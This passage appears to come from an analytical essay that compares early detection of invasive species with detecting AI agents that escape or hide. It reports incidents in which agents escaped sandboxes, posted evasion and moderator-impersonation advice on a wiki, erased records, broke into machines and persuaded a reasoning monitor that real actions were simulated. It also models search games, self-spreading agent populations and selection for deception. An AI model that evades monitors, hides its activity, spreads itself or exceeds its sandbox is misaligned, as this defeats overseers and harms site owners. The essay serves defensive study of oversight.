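On 4 September, four outside researchers from the Nightingale collective published a report on a second set of messages. They had searched for unauthorised agents after the attack on Hugging Face and found them in late August on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers that anyone could edit. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

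Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the agents posted 18,000 messages under 3,700 different names. The agents appear to have been taking a timed test of web research, and they left one another answers and advice on getting around OpenAI's restrictions.

Willison (2026) summarises the researchers' timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. In that timeline, agents first posted on DseWiki on 24 May, after making test edits on another wiki on 11 May. A moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and began removing them. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, then stopped on 22 June. A final burst of activity followed on 1 and 2 July.

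Other accounts give different durations. Ars Technica reports six weeks, which matches the period from 24 May to 2 July. Nolan reports roughly two months, which is closer to the time since the test edits on the other wiki.

The moderator noticed the intrusion after only nine days but seems to have treated it as ordinary spam. This closely resembles a cryptic invasion. The mistake was reasonable, since spam is common on public wikis and few moderators would have suspected a company's AI agents. The moderator could delete the pages without knowing the difference, but OpenAI and the public needed to know that AI agents were responsible.

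#### Were the agents hiding from the moderator?

DseWiki provides more direct evidence that agents worked against a person. When they noticed the deletions in June, they made backup copies of pages and told one another where to find them. Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* reports that messages also covered how to evade detection and keep communicating after a shutdown. According to Ars Technica, some posts contained suggestions for impersonating the site's moderators.

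Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge researcher who studies existential risk, read some of the messages and told Reuters that they resembled the workings of an underground network. But making a backup helps an agent survive removal rather than avoid notice. The agents also posted on a public website, and about half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, which an agent trying to hide its origin would be unlikely to choose.

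Some agents evidently passed on advice about hiding, while many others took no care to hide. Both observations may be correct, because thousands of accounts need not have shared a plan. The outside researchers had the posts and some server logs but not the agents' reasoning, so they could not check motives as Wijk and colleagues did.

#### When did OpenAI know?

Nobody outside OpenAI knows when the company recognised its agents on the wiki. The researchers found visits to the site from addresses linked to OpenAI. In Nolan's account, the agents' activity stopped abruptly after these visits, and the researchers inferred that OpenAI's staff had shut the agents down. If the shutdown happened on 22 June, the company found the agents within about 29 days of the first post. But Seetharaman and Satter describe OpenAI employees visiting after the episode, and those visits would not explain why it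 ended.

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks before the September report and had kept it quiet. "Weeks" is an odd way to describe the more than ten weeks between 22 June and the report. Perhaps a team stopped the agents without telling senior staff, which would fit what happened to the sighting in late May. The test may also have just ended.

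OpenAI has confirmed less than this. The day after the report appeared, the company acknowledged what it called the "wiki incident" and admitted that it had not disclosed the incident publicly. It classed the incident as misalignment, meaning that an AI system had not followed human intentions, and said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such cases. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that the company did not immediately reply when asked what it had known and why it had waited. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

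The agents went undetected for about one month if OpenAI found them in June, or about three months if nobody recognised them until late August. Any time after OpenAI knew was a delay in disclosure, for which people were responsible.

### What other websites recorded

Within days, Reuters reported that investigators had found traces of the agents on at least ten sites besides the wiki, including a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher had set up in 2008 and the personal websites of two Polish technology workers. None of those sites' owners answered Reuters' messages. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who were still finding new sites in September. Many of the sites were obscure, so perhaps nobody was watching and the agents had no need to hide.

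In October the security company Asymmetric Security reported signs that OpenAI's agents had probed 55 more websites between March and September, including those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Mayo Clinic (The Indian Express, 2026). These findings are harder to explain without concealment. The agents seem to have been looking for public statistics on health and other subjects, possibly for a test. If no one recognised the earliest activity until the October report, it went unnoticed for six or seven months.

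According to the company, agents erased some records of their activity or made them inaccessible. From 14 June they also opened private accounts on outside services, which limited what others could see. The agents changed tactics within days, whereas human attackers might take months or years. This variety made it harder to recognise that separate traces belonged to one campaign.

Some of this could have a less suspicious explanation. A private account can provide extra features as well as privacy. Some of the missing records passed through a service that deletes messages after 12 hours by default, so they would have disappeared whatever the agent intended. Asymmetric Security's researchers, who spent 48 hours on the investigation, thought the agents' reasoning could help show whether they had been covering their tracks. OpenAI holds the records of that reasoning, so outsiders cannot settle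 the question alone.

The website probes and the wiki messages may belong to the same episode. Activity against Australian organisations peaked between 16 and 21 June, almost exactly when the agents were busiest on DseWiki. In both places the agents used figures from Data USA, a website of American public statistics. If the two are connected, the moderator who deleted pages in June saw only a small part of the agents' activity.

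### Transcripts that nobody had read

In the incident that Anthropic is known to have taken longest to notice, the model hid nothing. In January, Claude Opus 4.6 was taking a hacking test when it accidentally cut off its own target, making the task impossible. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the model recognised this and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test's set-up prevented it. It then broke into someone else's machine and kept collecting credentials until it had used up its computing budget.

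After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,000 transcripts for similar behaviour and reported three incidents. Anthropic had the transcripts of the January case all along, but the AI agent it used for the search missed the set containing them. Staff discovered the case in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

The lag was about seven months, far longer than the median dwell time in Mandiant's cases. The comparison is limited, though, because an agent that tries to stop its own task is not behaving like an intruder who wants to stay. The company best placed to examine the evidence had it on file but did not read it, much as herbaria held specimens of the foreign reeds without recognising them.

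In another case, Anthropic disclosed in October that in July Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to detect and report it. As on DseWiki, the agent's message left a record where it was sent, but it looked like a familiar nuisance.

### Concealment or missed signals?

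The table lists the main cases. The "first signal" is the earliest known time when someone saw the activity or had a record of it, even if they did not understand it.

| Incident (2026) | Start | First signal | Recognition | Who noticed | Likely reason for the lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message board inside OpenAI | 12 May | About 26 May | About 26 May by one team, 20 July by those in charge | OpenAI | Staff saw signals but did not grasp them or pass them on |
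| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11 July | By 13 July | By 13 July as an intrusion, 20 July as the work of OpenAI's agents | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Mainly missed signals, though agents also evaded automated checks |
| Messages on DseWiki | 24 May | 2 June | Late August at the latest | Outside researchers, and OpenAI at an unknown date | The moderator apparently took them for spam |
| Probing of 55 more websites | March | Unknown | By 1 October | Asymmetric Security | Unresolved, because records are missing and motives unknown |
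| Break-in during an Anthropic test | January | January, in transcripts | August | Anthropic | Nobody had read the transcripts, and a search missed them |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | July | July, marked as spam | About two months later | Anthropic | Apparently mistaken for spam |

In the cases with good records, most of the delay came from missed signals. OpenAI's staff had seen the message board almost seven weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic held complete transcripts of the January break-in. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack. The company designed that monitoring with hindsight, but the estimate implies that the agents' reasoning and actions were already enough to reveal them.

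The case for concealment is strongest for the 55 websites, where agents may have destroyed the evidence needed to judge it. The July transcripts also provide some evidence of concealment. The small scale of the tampering may not reflect restraint, because a large share of the agents on the board stopped running early on 12 July, before many could submit their work. Their techniques had improved markedly over the previous three days, and with another week some agents might have used them for more than tests.

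Agents have so far been willing to hide and somewhat skilled at it, but there is little sign that hiding kept people from noticing them. A developer that acted on every early signal would probably have shortened most of these lags. It is less clear that acting on early signals would be enough against agents that hid from people as persistently as these agents tried to deceive a scorer.

Like Mandiant's dwell times, the list of known cases covers only what somebody discovered, so it over-represents cases in which people missed visible signs. Suppose agents left obvious traces in ten incidents and hid their actions well in ten others. If investigators found 80 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second, they would know of eight incidents with obvious traces and one that was well hidden. Concealment would look rare even though it had occurred in half of the incidents.

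The recorded lags are also probably shorter than the true ones. An incident that began in June 2026 and was discovered by early December could have gone unnoticed for at most about six months. One that stays hidden for two years will not enter the record until 2028. Later lists of the 2026 incidents will therefore probably include longer lags, just as lake mud showed that the spiny water flea had arrived earlier than first recorded.

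## What changes when the hidden party responds to the search?

The lag formula uses a fixed chance of finding each individual. That chance is no longer fixed when the hidden party tries to predict the search, as OpenAI's agents did when they guessed what a scorer would check. It then depends on what the hidden party expects the searcher to do, so a search method has no single sensitivity.

### Two places to look

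Suppose a team has time to search only one of two sites. Site A is open ground, where a search has a 0.8 probability of finding a target that is present. Site B is thick scrub, where that probability is 0.2. A passive invader lands at A nine times in ten. Searching A therefore finds it with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and searching B with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the team should always search A.

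An evader that knows this plan goes to B, and the team never finds it. Always searching B fails in the same way, because the evader then goes to A.

The team does better by choosing at random. If it searches A one time in five, it finds a target at A with probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and a target at B with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The evader gains nothing from picking one site over the other, even if it knows the odds. No plan can guarantee more than 0.16, because an evader who goes to A one time in five is found with probability 0.16 whichever site the team searches. In general, if searches succeed with probability *a* at one site and *b* at the other, the team should search the first with probability *b*/(*a* + *b*), which guarantees a detection probability of *ab*/(*a* + *b*).

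Mathematicians call this a zero-sum game, since whatever one side gains the other loses. Bahamondes and Dahan (2023), in *Hide-and-Seek Game with Capacitated Locations and Imperfect Detection*, trace it to a game that John von Neumann described in 1953, in which one player picks a square on a grid and the other tries to name a row or column that contains it. They also credit Gal and Casas, who in 2014 modelled a prey animal choosing where to hide from a predator that may overlook it. The two-site example is a small case of that model. Bahamondes and Dahan had in mind police searches of warehouses, where sniffer dogs work better in some buildings than in others.

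The team can publish its odds, as long as nobody can predict the next search. But it has to spend four fifths of its time at B, where its searches usually fail. The game also changes which improvements help most. Raising the success rate at A from 0.8 to 1 would raise the chance of finding the passive invader from 0.72 to 0.90, but would lift the guarantee against an evader only from 0.16 to 0.167. Raising the rate at B from 0.2 to 0.4 would lift that guarantee to 0.27, but would not help a team that always searches A.

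### What the insurance costs

Random searching works as insurance against an evader, and the team pays for it by finding fewer passive invaders.

| Share of searches at A | Chance of finding a passive invader | Chance of finding an evader who knows the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.72 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Full insurance reduces the team's success against passive invaders by more than three quarters. Each tenth of its effort that the team moves from A to B lowers its success against passive invaders by 0.07 and raises its success against an evader by 0.02. A team that only wants to find as many targets as possible should therefore ignore evaders unless they make up more than seven ninths of all targets. If one target in ten is an evader, insurance is worthwhile only if finding an evader is worth at least 31.5 times as much as finding a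 passive invader. That is unlikely for most snails, but it could be true of an AI agent that controls a company's servers.

Searching at random to guard against a target that responds lowers the chance of finding a passive one, but the loss is smaller when the team can search repeatedly. *Computing Optimal Strategies for a Search Game in Discrete Locations* (2023) credits the statistician David Blackwell with discovering that the best search for a target that does not respond is simple to calculate. The searcher always goes next to the place with the best chance of success per hour, given the failures so far. Here the searcher checks A three times, B six times and then A again, which finds the passive invader with probability 0.97. Ten random searches find it with probability 0.83. Searching at random therefore lowers the probability of finding it by about 0.15, compared with 0.56 when the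 team can search only once.

The result also depends on whether the evader can move between searches. An evader that knows Blackwell's schedule but has to stay in one place would choose B, where the six searches find it with probability 0.74. One that can move would always be at whichever site is not being searched, so all ten searches would miss it. Random searching finds either kind of evader with probability 0.83, provided that the evader cannot see where the team is going next. An agent that can read the monitoring schedule and move its work between machines is therefore much harder to find than one that can only choose a good hiding place at the start.

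In some searches, a searcher can follow a tip and lose little time if it is false. Suppose someone hides an object in one of ten boxes, each box takes an hour to open, and opening the right one always reveals the object. Opening the boxes in random order takes 5.5 hours on average, wherever the object is. If a tip points to one box, the searcher can open that box first and the rest in random order. This takes one hour if the tip is right and six hours on average if it is wrong, only half an hour longer than ignoring the tip. Angelopoulos, Lidbetter and Panagiotou (2024), in *Search Games with Predictions*, prove that for searches of this kind no other plan offers a better trade-off between using the tip and guarding against a false one.

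They also show why trusting the tip completely stops working when a search can miss. The searcher keeps reopening the same box, because every failure might be an oversight, and if the tip is wrong the search never ends. The searcher has to keep checking the other boxes often enough to put a limit on the expected wait.

### The price of hiding

Hiding also has disadvantages for the evader. An agent that limits its use of a processor to avoid attention gets less done, and an animal that avoids unfamiliar places may miss food. A rough estimate of the disadvantage comes from applying the lag formula to a population that starts with ten individuals and grows at 0.5 a year, and then to others with half the growth rate, one tenth of the visibility, or both.

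| Growth rate per year (r) | Finding rate per individual (θ) | Median lag | Population by then | Population after 16.3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00001 | 16.3 years | 34,700 | 34,700 |
| 0.5 | 0.000001 | 20.9 years | 347,000 | 34,700 |
| 0.25 | 0.00001 | 29.8 years | 17,300 | 590 |
| 0.25 | 0.000001 | 39.0 years | 173,000 | 590 |

A population that halves its growth rate and cuts its visibility tenfold stays hidden for a median of 39 years, by which time it has about 173,000 members. At 16.3 years, the median time to detect a population that does not hide, the hidden population has only about 590 members, a fifty-ninth as many as the other. Slower growth causes most of the delay. Halving the growth rate alone adds 13.5 years, while reducing visibility alone adds only 4.6.

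Whether this trade-off helps the evader depends on what it needs. Suppose it needs to reach a certain size and has no deadline. The expected number of finds by then is roughly θ/r times that size, so hiding helps if it reduces visibility by a larger factor than it reduces growth. In the example, hiding cuts visibility tenfold and growth twofold. The hidden population takes 32.6 years to reach 34,700, but it has an 87 per cent chance of getting there unnoticed, compared with 50 per cent for the population that does not hide. If hiding had halved visibility and cut growth to a quarter, it would have made discovery by that size more likely.

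A deadline can make hiding the worse choice. After 20 years the hidden population has about 1,500 members, so if it needed 34,700 by then, hiding would guarantee failure. Mandiant's figures on human intruders fit this reasoning, with spies staying hidden for months and extortionists revealing themselves within days. A spy may need only one foothold, and hiding works best for an intruder that wants to stay small, because it has no growth to give up. Where nobody is looking, hiding slows the evader's growth and brings no benefit.

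The example probably understates how much hiding slows growth, because net growth is additions minus losses. Suppose a population adds 0.8 new members per member each year and loses 0.3, for net growth of 0.5. If hiding halves the additions but leaves the losses unchanged, net growth falls to 0.1, which is a drop of 80% rather than half. If losses were above 0.4, the population would shrink, so a population that hides too cautiously can die out without anyone finding it.

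### A population that has to be large to grow

In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) start from the same balance of additions and losses. They ask when a population of AI agents would grow by breaking into computers to run more agents. They count only active systems that can help add others. This includes a running agent that joins the group, as happened on OpenAI's message board, but not a stored copy of a model.

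In the simplest version, each agent works alone. In each round, an agent's attempt to add others succeeds with probability *q*, and a success adds κ agents on average. The population also loses a fraction μ of its members each round, because they run out of computing budget, lose access or are shut down. The population grows if κ*q* is greater than μ, regardless of its size, because ten times as many agents produce ten times the additions and ten times the losses.

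Collaboration changes this. If the agents share discoveries and divide up the work, a larger group has a better chance of getting past a given defence. Crawley and Tanaka give the probability that a group of *N* agents succeeds as

*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*₀)(*N*/*N*₀)^(−β)

where *p*₀ is the success rate that someone has measured for a group of size *N*₀, and β is the gain from collaboration. Every doubling of the group multiplies its chance of failure by 2^(−β). The population grows once *p*(*N*) exceeds μ/κ, so there can be a threshold size below which it dwindles and above which it takes off. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who with a colleague reported in 1932 that goldfish in a group survived longer than a goldfish alone.

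In Crawley and Tanaka's worked case, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds that they succeed 10 per cent of the time. The agents would need a 20 per cent success rate to replace their losses, so the test population shrinks. With β at 0.035, the success rate reaches 20 per cent at about 463 agents, so a laboratory that tested only 16 would see no danger even though 500 of the same agents could multiply.

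The figure of 463 is illustrative and depends heavily on β. Crawley and Tanaka fitted β to OpenAI's published results for 1, 4 and 16 agents on a test of exploiting known software flaws, and got values from 0.025 to 0.069. With those values, the threshold in the worked case ranges from about 1,800 agents down to about 90. Each fit uses only three group sizes, and the test did not involve adding agents to a population. Crawley and Tanaka do not say that any existing population is near a threshold. They point out that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published results for groups working on security tasks stop at 16.

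For hidden populations, the most important assumption is that μ is constant, so an agent in a group of 10,000 is no more likely to be lost than one in a group of ten. Crawley and Tanaka suggest, as a natural extension, letting losses rise with population size, because larger groups attract more attention. Even a small rise would matter, because in their worked case doubling the population from 463 to 926 raises the success rate only from 20 to 21.9 per cent. If the doubling also raised each agent's risk of loss by more than a tenth, the larger population would shrink.

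There are good reasons to expect losses to rise as a group grows, since more agents leave more traces and finding one copy may help investigators find the rest. But larger groups could also protect their members, as agents on DseWiki tried to do by backing up pages that a moderator was deleting. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

Agents that hide should suffer fewer losses, but they would also have to communicate less, which lowers β. If hiding cut losses by a quarter and halved β, the threshold would fall only slightly, from 463 to about 420. If hiding halved β without reducing losses, the threshold would rise to about 13,400. A hidden population that depends on collaboration therefore has a strong reason to keep communicating, and searchers can find its messages.

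### Does removal breed better hiders?

So far, the evader itself has adjusted to the search. *Evolvable AI*, a paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, argues that a population can also adjust without any member planning it. The paper distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which AI systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which systems reproduce without human control. In a passage that the philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, it warns that any imperfect control will "select for the capability to circumvent the control", as widespread antibiotic use promotes resistant bacteria. Hand-weeding similarly selected for barnyard grass that weeders failed to spot.

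Searching does select for whatever is harder to find, but repeated searches can still remove everything. Suppose a population of a million copies includes one that is harder to find, and each sweep removes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies and has a 50 per cent chance of removing the elusive one. Although every sweep favours the elusive copy, four sweeps leave only about a 7 per cent chance that any copy survives, provided nothing reproduces between sweeps. People have cleared islands of rats in this way, using imperfect traps and poison.

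Now suppose that the survivors multiply back to a million after each sweep. If the elusive copy survives the first sweep, its descendants outnumber the ordinary copies by more than ten to one after the fourth sweep. *Quantitative logics for directed evolution of an asexual population* describes the same effect in bacteria, where a strong antibiotic helps the few resistant cells spread by killing their competitors. The outcome depends on whether the next sweep comes before the population recovers. Copies that doubled every hour would grow a hundredfold in under seven hours, so searchers would have far less time between sweeps than a rat eradication team has.

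Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, work out when control favours obedience and when it favours deception. They compare AI systems that openly serve themselves with ones that comply with what people want, ones that only appear to comply, and ones that reproduce outside human control. When people judge a system to be self-serving, they cut the number of copies it makes, but they misjudge one system in ten. A system loses 10 per cent of its copies by complying, 15 per cent by pretending to comply and 20 per cent by escaping.

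With these numbers, genuine compliance spreads fastest only if the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 per cent of a system's copies. Open self-interest spreads faster when the penalty is smaller. Pretending spreads faster when it is larger, because people sometimes punish compliant systems by mistake but never punish successful pretenders. At a penalty of 90 per cent, for example, a pretender keeps 85 per cent of its copies and a compliant system keeps about 82 per cent.

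The burdens assigned to each behaviour are invented and the pretenders never get caught, so we can infer little about real systems from the range itself. The effect of mistakes is more informative. If people misjudged one system in 20 instead of one in ten, the upper limit would disappear and even the harshest penalty would favour compliance over pretending. If pretending were less burdensome than complying, no penalty would work. Harsher punishment is therefore a poor substitute for better judgement, at least in a population whose members reproduce according to their results.

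### Do present agents meet the conditions?

Natural selection can improve how agents hide over generations only if agents copy themselves, the copies differ, and they inherit the differences that helped their predecessors survive. Present agents only partly meet these conditions.

AI agents have copied themselves in laboratory tests, but not in any known population outside the laboratory. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) write in *Reply to Boudry* that the self-copying seen so far is "not yet a consequence of evolution", though they think it opens the way to uncontrolled evolution.

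Exact copies of a model have identical weights, so a sweep that removed some of them could not favor weights that are better at avoiding detection. Copies can still differ in their instructions, tools and saved notes, and retraining can change their weights. When an agent installs a different model, as in Palisade's tests, the change is far larger than a mutation, but the new model inherits nothing from the old one's weights.

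Copies of an AI agent inherit its weights exactly. What an agent learns during a task is normally lost when the task ends, unless the agent saves it where others can use it, as OpenAI's agents did in July. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, lists the inheritance of acquired traits as one reason AI could evolve faster than organisms.

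Survival also has to depend on hiding. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that it does not, because a deployed model's skill at deception has no effect on its future spread. Companies decide which models to run, and Boudry argues that they respond to deception by retraining models to remove it. On this view, present AI is domesticated, like a dog breed. Boudry accepts that AI systems reproducing in the wild would be dangerous and hard to eliminate, as Boudry and Simon Friederich argued earlier in *The Selfish Machine*.

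Boudry is right about most deployed agents, but the objection is weaker for training, where developers reinforce whatever behaviour scores well. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of giving it up. Imperfect control produced concealment even though no agent copied itself or escaped. Domestication can itself favour undetected deception, because companies can retrain a model only to remove the deception they notice.

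Müller and colleagues argue in their reply that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its outward behaviour and may miss rare, catastrophic failures. Boudry answers that dog breeders worked the same way for millennia. But OpenAI's agents had read the paper describing their test, which gave them knowledge of the selection criteria that a dog could not have.

How close the "ecosystem" scenario is is a matter of judgement. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators will find it difficult to use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone defines measurable thresholds. Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a truly catastrophic outcome. That precedent is only partly reassuring, because viruses that alter their own code do so in ways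 that a programmer gave them.

Agents that can reason about a search can adapt to it without selection. OpenAI's agents improved their techniques within days, without anyone removing the less skilled ones first. Selection would matter more in an escaped population, because each incomplete sweep would leave behind the copies that were hardest to find, even if none of them understood why they had survived.

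## Which early-detection methods still work against concealment?

Most methods of finding invasive species were developed for targets that know nothing about the search. Some fail once the target can work out what the searcher is looking for, but others still work because they rely on traces or witnesses that the target does not control.

### Lists of known threats

One of the cheapest methods is to list species that have done harm elsewhere and watch for them. This works only if the next invader has already done harm somewhere and people recognise it. The European Union's regulatory list includes 114 invasive species. Sun and colleagues note that only about a tenth of non-native species have documented ecological effects. Programmes that rely on lists often overlook the rest.

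Security teams keep similar lists of harmful files and suspicious accounts. Volunteers tried the same approach after the report on DseWiki appeared. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, a German AI researcher, gave an AI agent the odd names and repeated phrases from the wiki and had it search for them elsewhere. According to Axios, a group of volunteers that includes Wiedermann-Möller soon found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites. Most of the sites had only a handful of these posts, and nobody had linked most of the new sites to a particular company.

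An agent that changed its name and wording from site to site would escape this kind of search, so lists are least effective against the agents that are best at hiding. They are still worth keeping because they take little effort and many agents have not disguised themselves this way.

### Inspection at points of entry

Port and airport inspections work if invaders use the routes that inspectors watch. Inspectors at Paris's international airport intercepted at least 700 fruit flies, but nobody knows how many got through.

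Starry stonewort, a large Eurasian alga, spreads between North American lakes mainly on boats. Agencies inspect boats at some public ramps, but inspections are probably rare at private ramps, such as those of resorts and yacht clubs. *A within-lake occupancy model for starry stonewort, Nitellopsis obtusa* (Bajcz, Glisson and colleagues, 2024) found hints that the alga was more likely to grow near private ramps than near public ones. Much of the difference came from a single lake, but there is no sign that private ramps are safer.

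For an AI agent, the checkpoint is the boundary of its sandbox. OpenAI had blocked its agents' direct route to the internet, but they got out through a shared service they had permission to use. Anthropic's boundary failed because somebody had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

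Unlike a fragment of alga, which reaches an uninspected ramp by chance, an agent can search for an unmonitored way out. Anthropic therefore asks outside testers to have the model try to escape its sandbox before a test begins, under close supervision and without internet access. This can reveal routes the testers overlooked, provided the model tries as hard in the rehearsal as it would later.

### Effort directed to likely sites

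Surveyors can't search a whole lake, so they start where an invader is most likely to be. For starry stonewort, Bajcz and colleagues recommend searching shallow, wave-exposed water near boat ramps, preferably in late summer. They based this advice on nearly 23,000 samples from 23 infested lakes in Minnesota and Wisconsin, where surveyors dragged a rake along the bottom and identified whatever came up.

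Even where the alga is growing, one toss of the rake has an estimated 63 per cent chance of finding it with an average amount of other vegetation, and about a 38 per cent chance where other plants are abundant, especially the alga's look-alike relatives. If tosses were independent, three would find it 95 per cent of the time in average vegetation and 76 per cent in dense vegetation. The real improvement is probably smaller, because the plants that fill the rake on one toss will also fill it on the next.

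AI developers also choose where to focus their monitoring, and in 2026 much of it was in the wrong place. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of agents' reasoning on internal coding work, not on research and testing. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The break-ins at both companies happened during tests, where developers had also switched off some of their products' usual safeguards.

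Nothing suggests that the agents chose to misbehave in tests because monitoring was weaker there. But an agent that knew where its developer was looking could choose to misbehave where monitoring was weaker, whereas the alga will keep growing near boat ramps however often surveyors go there. Searching at random limits what an agent gains from this knowledge.

### Environmental DNA

Fish cannot stop shedding DNA. Biologists detect it by filtering a water sample and running a laboratory test that copies any DNA matching the target species until there is enough to measure. Biologists using this method assume that the DNA came from a live animal nearby, which is not always true.

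The best-known early use of environmental DNA was in the canals around Chicago, which connect the Mississippi basin to Lake Michigan. Bighead and silver carp, two large Asian species, had spread up the Mississippi, and engineers had built electric barriers to keep them out of the Great Lakes. In *Sight-unseen detection of rare aquatic species using environmental DNA* (2011), Jerde, Mahon and colleagues reported finding carp DNA where nets and electric stunning had caught no carp. The University of Notre Dame's *Prestigious journal validates Asian carp research* reports that the team tested more than 1,000 two-litre samples, and that some of the DNA came from a harbour on Lake Michigan, many miles beyond the barriers.

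*Environmental DNA (eDNA) detects the invasive rusty crayfish Orconectes rusticus* (Dougherty, Larson and colleagues, 2016) compared eDNA with trapping in 12 lakes in Wisconsin and Michigan. Traps caught rusty crayfish in nine lakes. Water samples contained the crayfish's DNA in all nine and in two others where traps caught none.

In each of those two lakes, only one of the ten samples was positive. If every sample has a one in ten chance of containing detectable DNA, ten samples will miss the crayfish about 35 per cent of the time. The number of samples needed also depends on how clear the water is. Dougherty and colleagues estimate that two or three samples might give a 95 per cent chance of detecting a sparse population in a very clear lake, but that a murky one might need as many as 60.

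The two extra lakes may not have held any crayfish. Both connect to waters that rusty crayfish have invaded, so the DNA could have come from there. At one of the lakes, the team set its traps before sampling the water, and the traps could have contaminated it, although the control samples were clean. eDNA is also not always more sensitive than trapping. Dougherty and colleagues cite a French study that found the DNA of another crayfish species in only 59 per cent of the ponds where traps had caught it.

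An AI agent's nearest equivalent to shed DNA is the computing power it has to use. A busy processor does not prove that anyone is misusing it, much as carp DNA in a canal does not prove that a live carp is there.

### Reports from the public

Crews spent more than 9,600 hours sampling the Chicago waterways above the barriers between 2010 and 2012 and caught no bighead or silver carp. Yet in June 2010 commercial fishermen caught an 8.9-kilogram bighead carp in Lake Calumet (Schultz, Lance and colleagues, 2013, *ECALS Milestone Report*). People who are on the water for their own reasons can cover far more of it than any survey, but they have to recognise what they see and report it to someone who can act.

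For AI agents, the equivalent of the fishermen is anyone whose website or computers an agent uses. Hugging Face noticed the break-in about a week before OpenAI connected it with its own agents. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion into the software package repository RubyGems, only after outsiders made them public.

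An agent cannot control every bystander, but it can leave a message that looks like an ordinary nuisance. Claude Haiku 4.5's false tip to Philadelphia police on 18 July passed for spam, although the model had no apparent intention to hide. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. An agent trying to avoid reports could also use only websites that nobody visits.

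### Re-examining archives

Old records can reveal an invader that nobody recognised at the time, as herbarium sheets did for the common reed. This works if the evidence was archived, has survived and can still be understood.

Anthropic carried out what may be the largest search of this kind for AI agents. After its first search missed the January break-in, it widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million (about 2 per cent), which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding all four is encouraging, but it was not a demanding test because Anthropic already knew what they looked like.

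An agent that cannot alter an archive can still shape what goes into it, including the explanations it gives for its own actions.

### What an evader cannot control

The methods most likely to work against concealment use signals the target cannot suppress or records it cannot reach. Combining methods also helps, but only if they fail for different reasons. Two monitors that each miss one case in ten will together miss only one in a hundred if their misses are independent, but they will still miss one in ten if the same plausible excuse fools both. An agent trying to avoid detection will look for such an excuse.

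Biologists have compared detection methods that have different weaknesses. Bopp et al. (2024) tested water for grass carp DNA at sites where receivers could also detect fish carrying acoustic tags. In 65 per cent of the weeks with positive DNA samples, a receiver had detected a tagged fish one to six days earlier. Untagged fish or leftover DNA could explain the positive samples in the other weeks. Agreement between the two methods is better evidence than a repeat of the same laboratory test, because a contaminated water sample cannot set off an acoustic receiver.

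#### Reasoning that persuades a monitor

Anthropic's tests show how an agent's explanations can mislead a monitor. In the most worrying of its four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic later tested new monitors, which read models' reasoning, on the four incidents. They caught the other three but missed this one because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real.

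Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and attributes the mistake to biased reasoning, so a model can mislead a monitor unintentionally. A model that tried to mislead monitors might do so more often, and a second monitor would help little if both accepted the model's explanations.

In a further experiment, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the original model's actions one at a time, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real, so a monitor that sees only actions and results may be harder to persuade. But it would miss the evidence of intentions that written reasoning often contains, so it makes more sense to run it alongside a monitor that reads the reasoning.

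Questioning the model afterwards is a weaker check. Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers about whether it might have caused harm, and it admitted the possibility more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answer.

#### Bills, logs and outsiders

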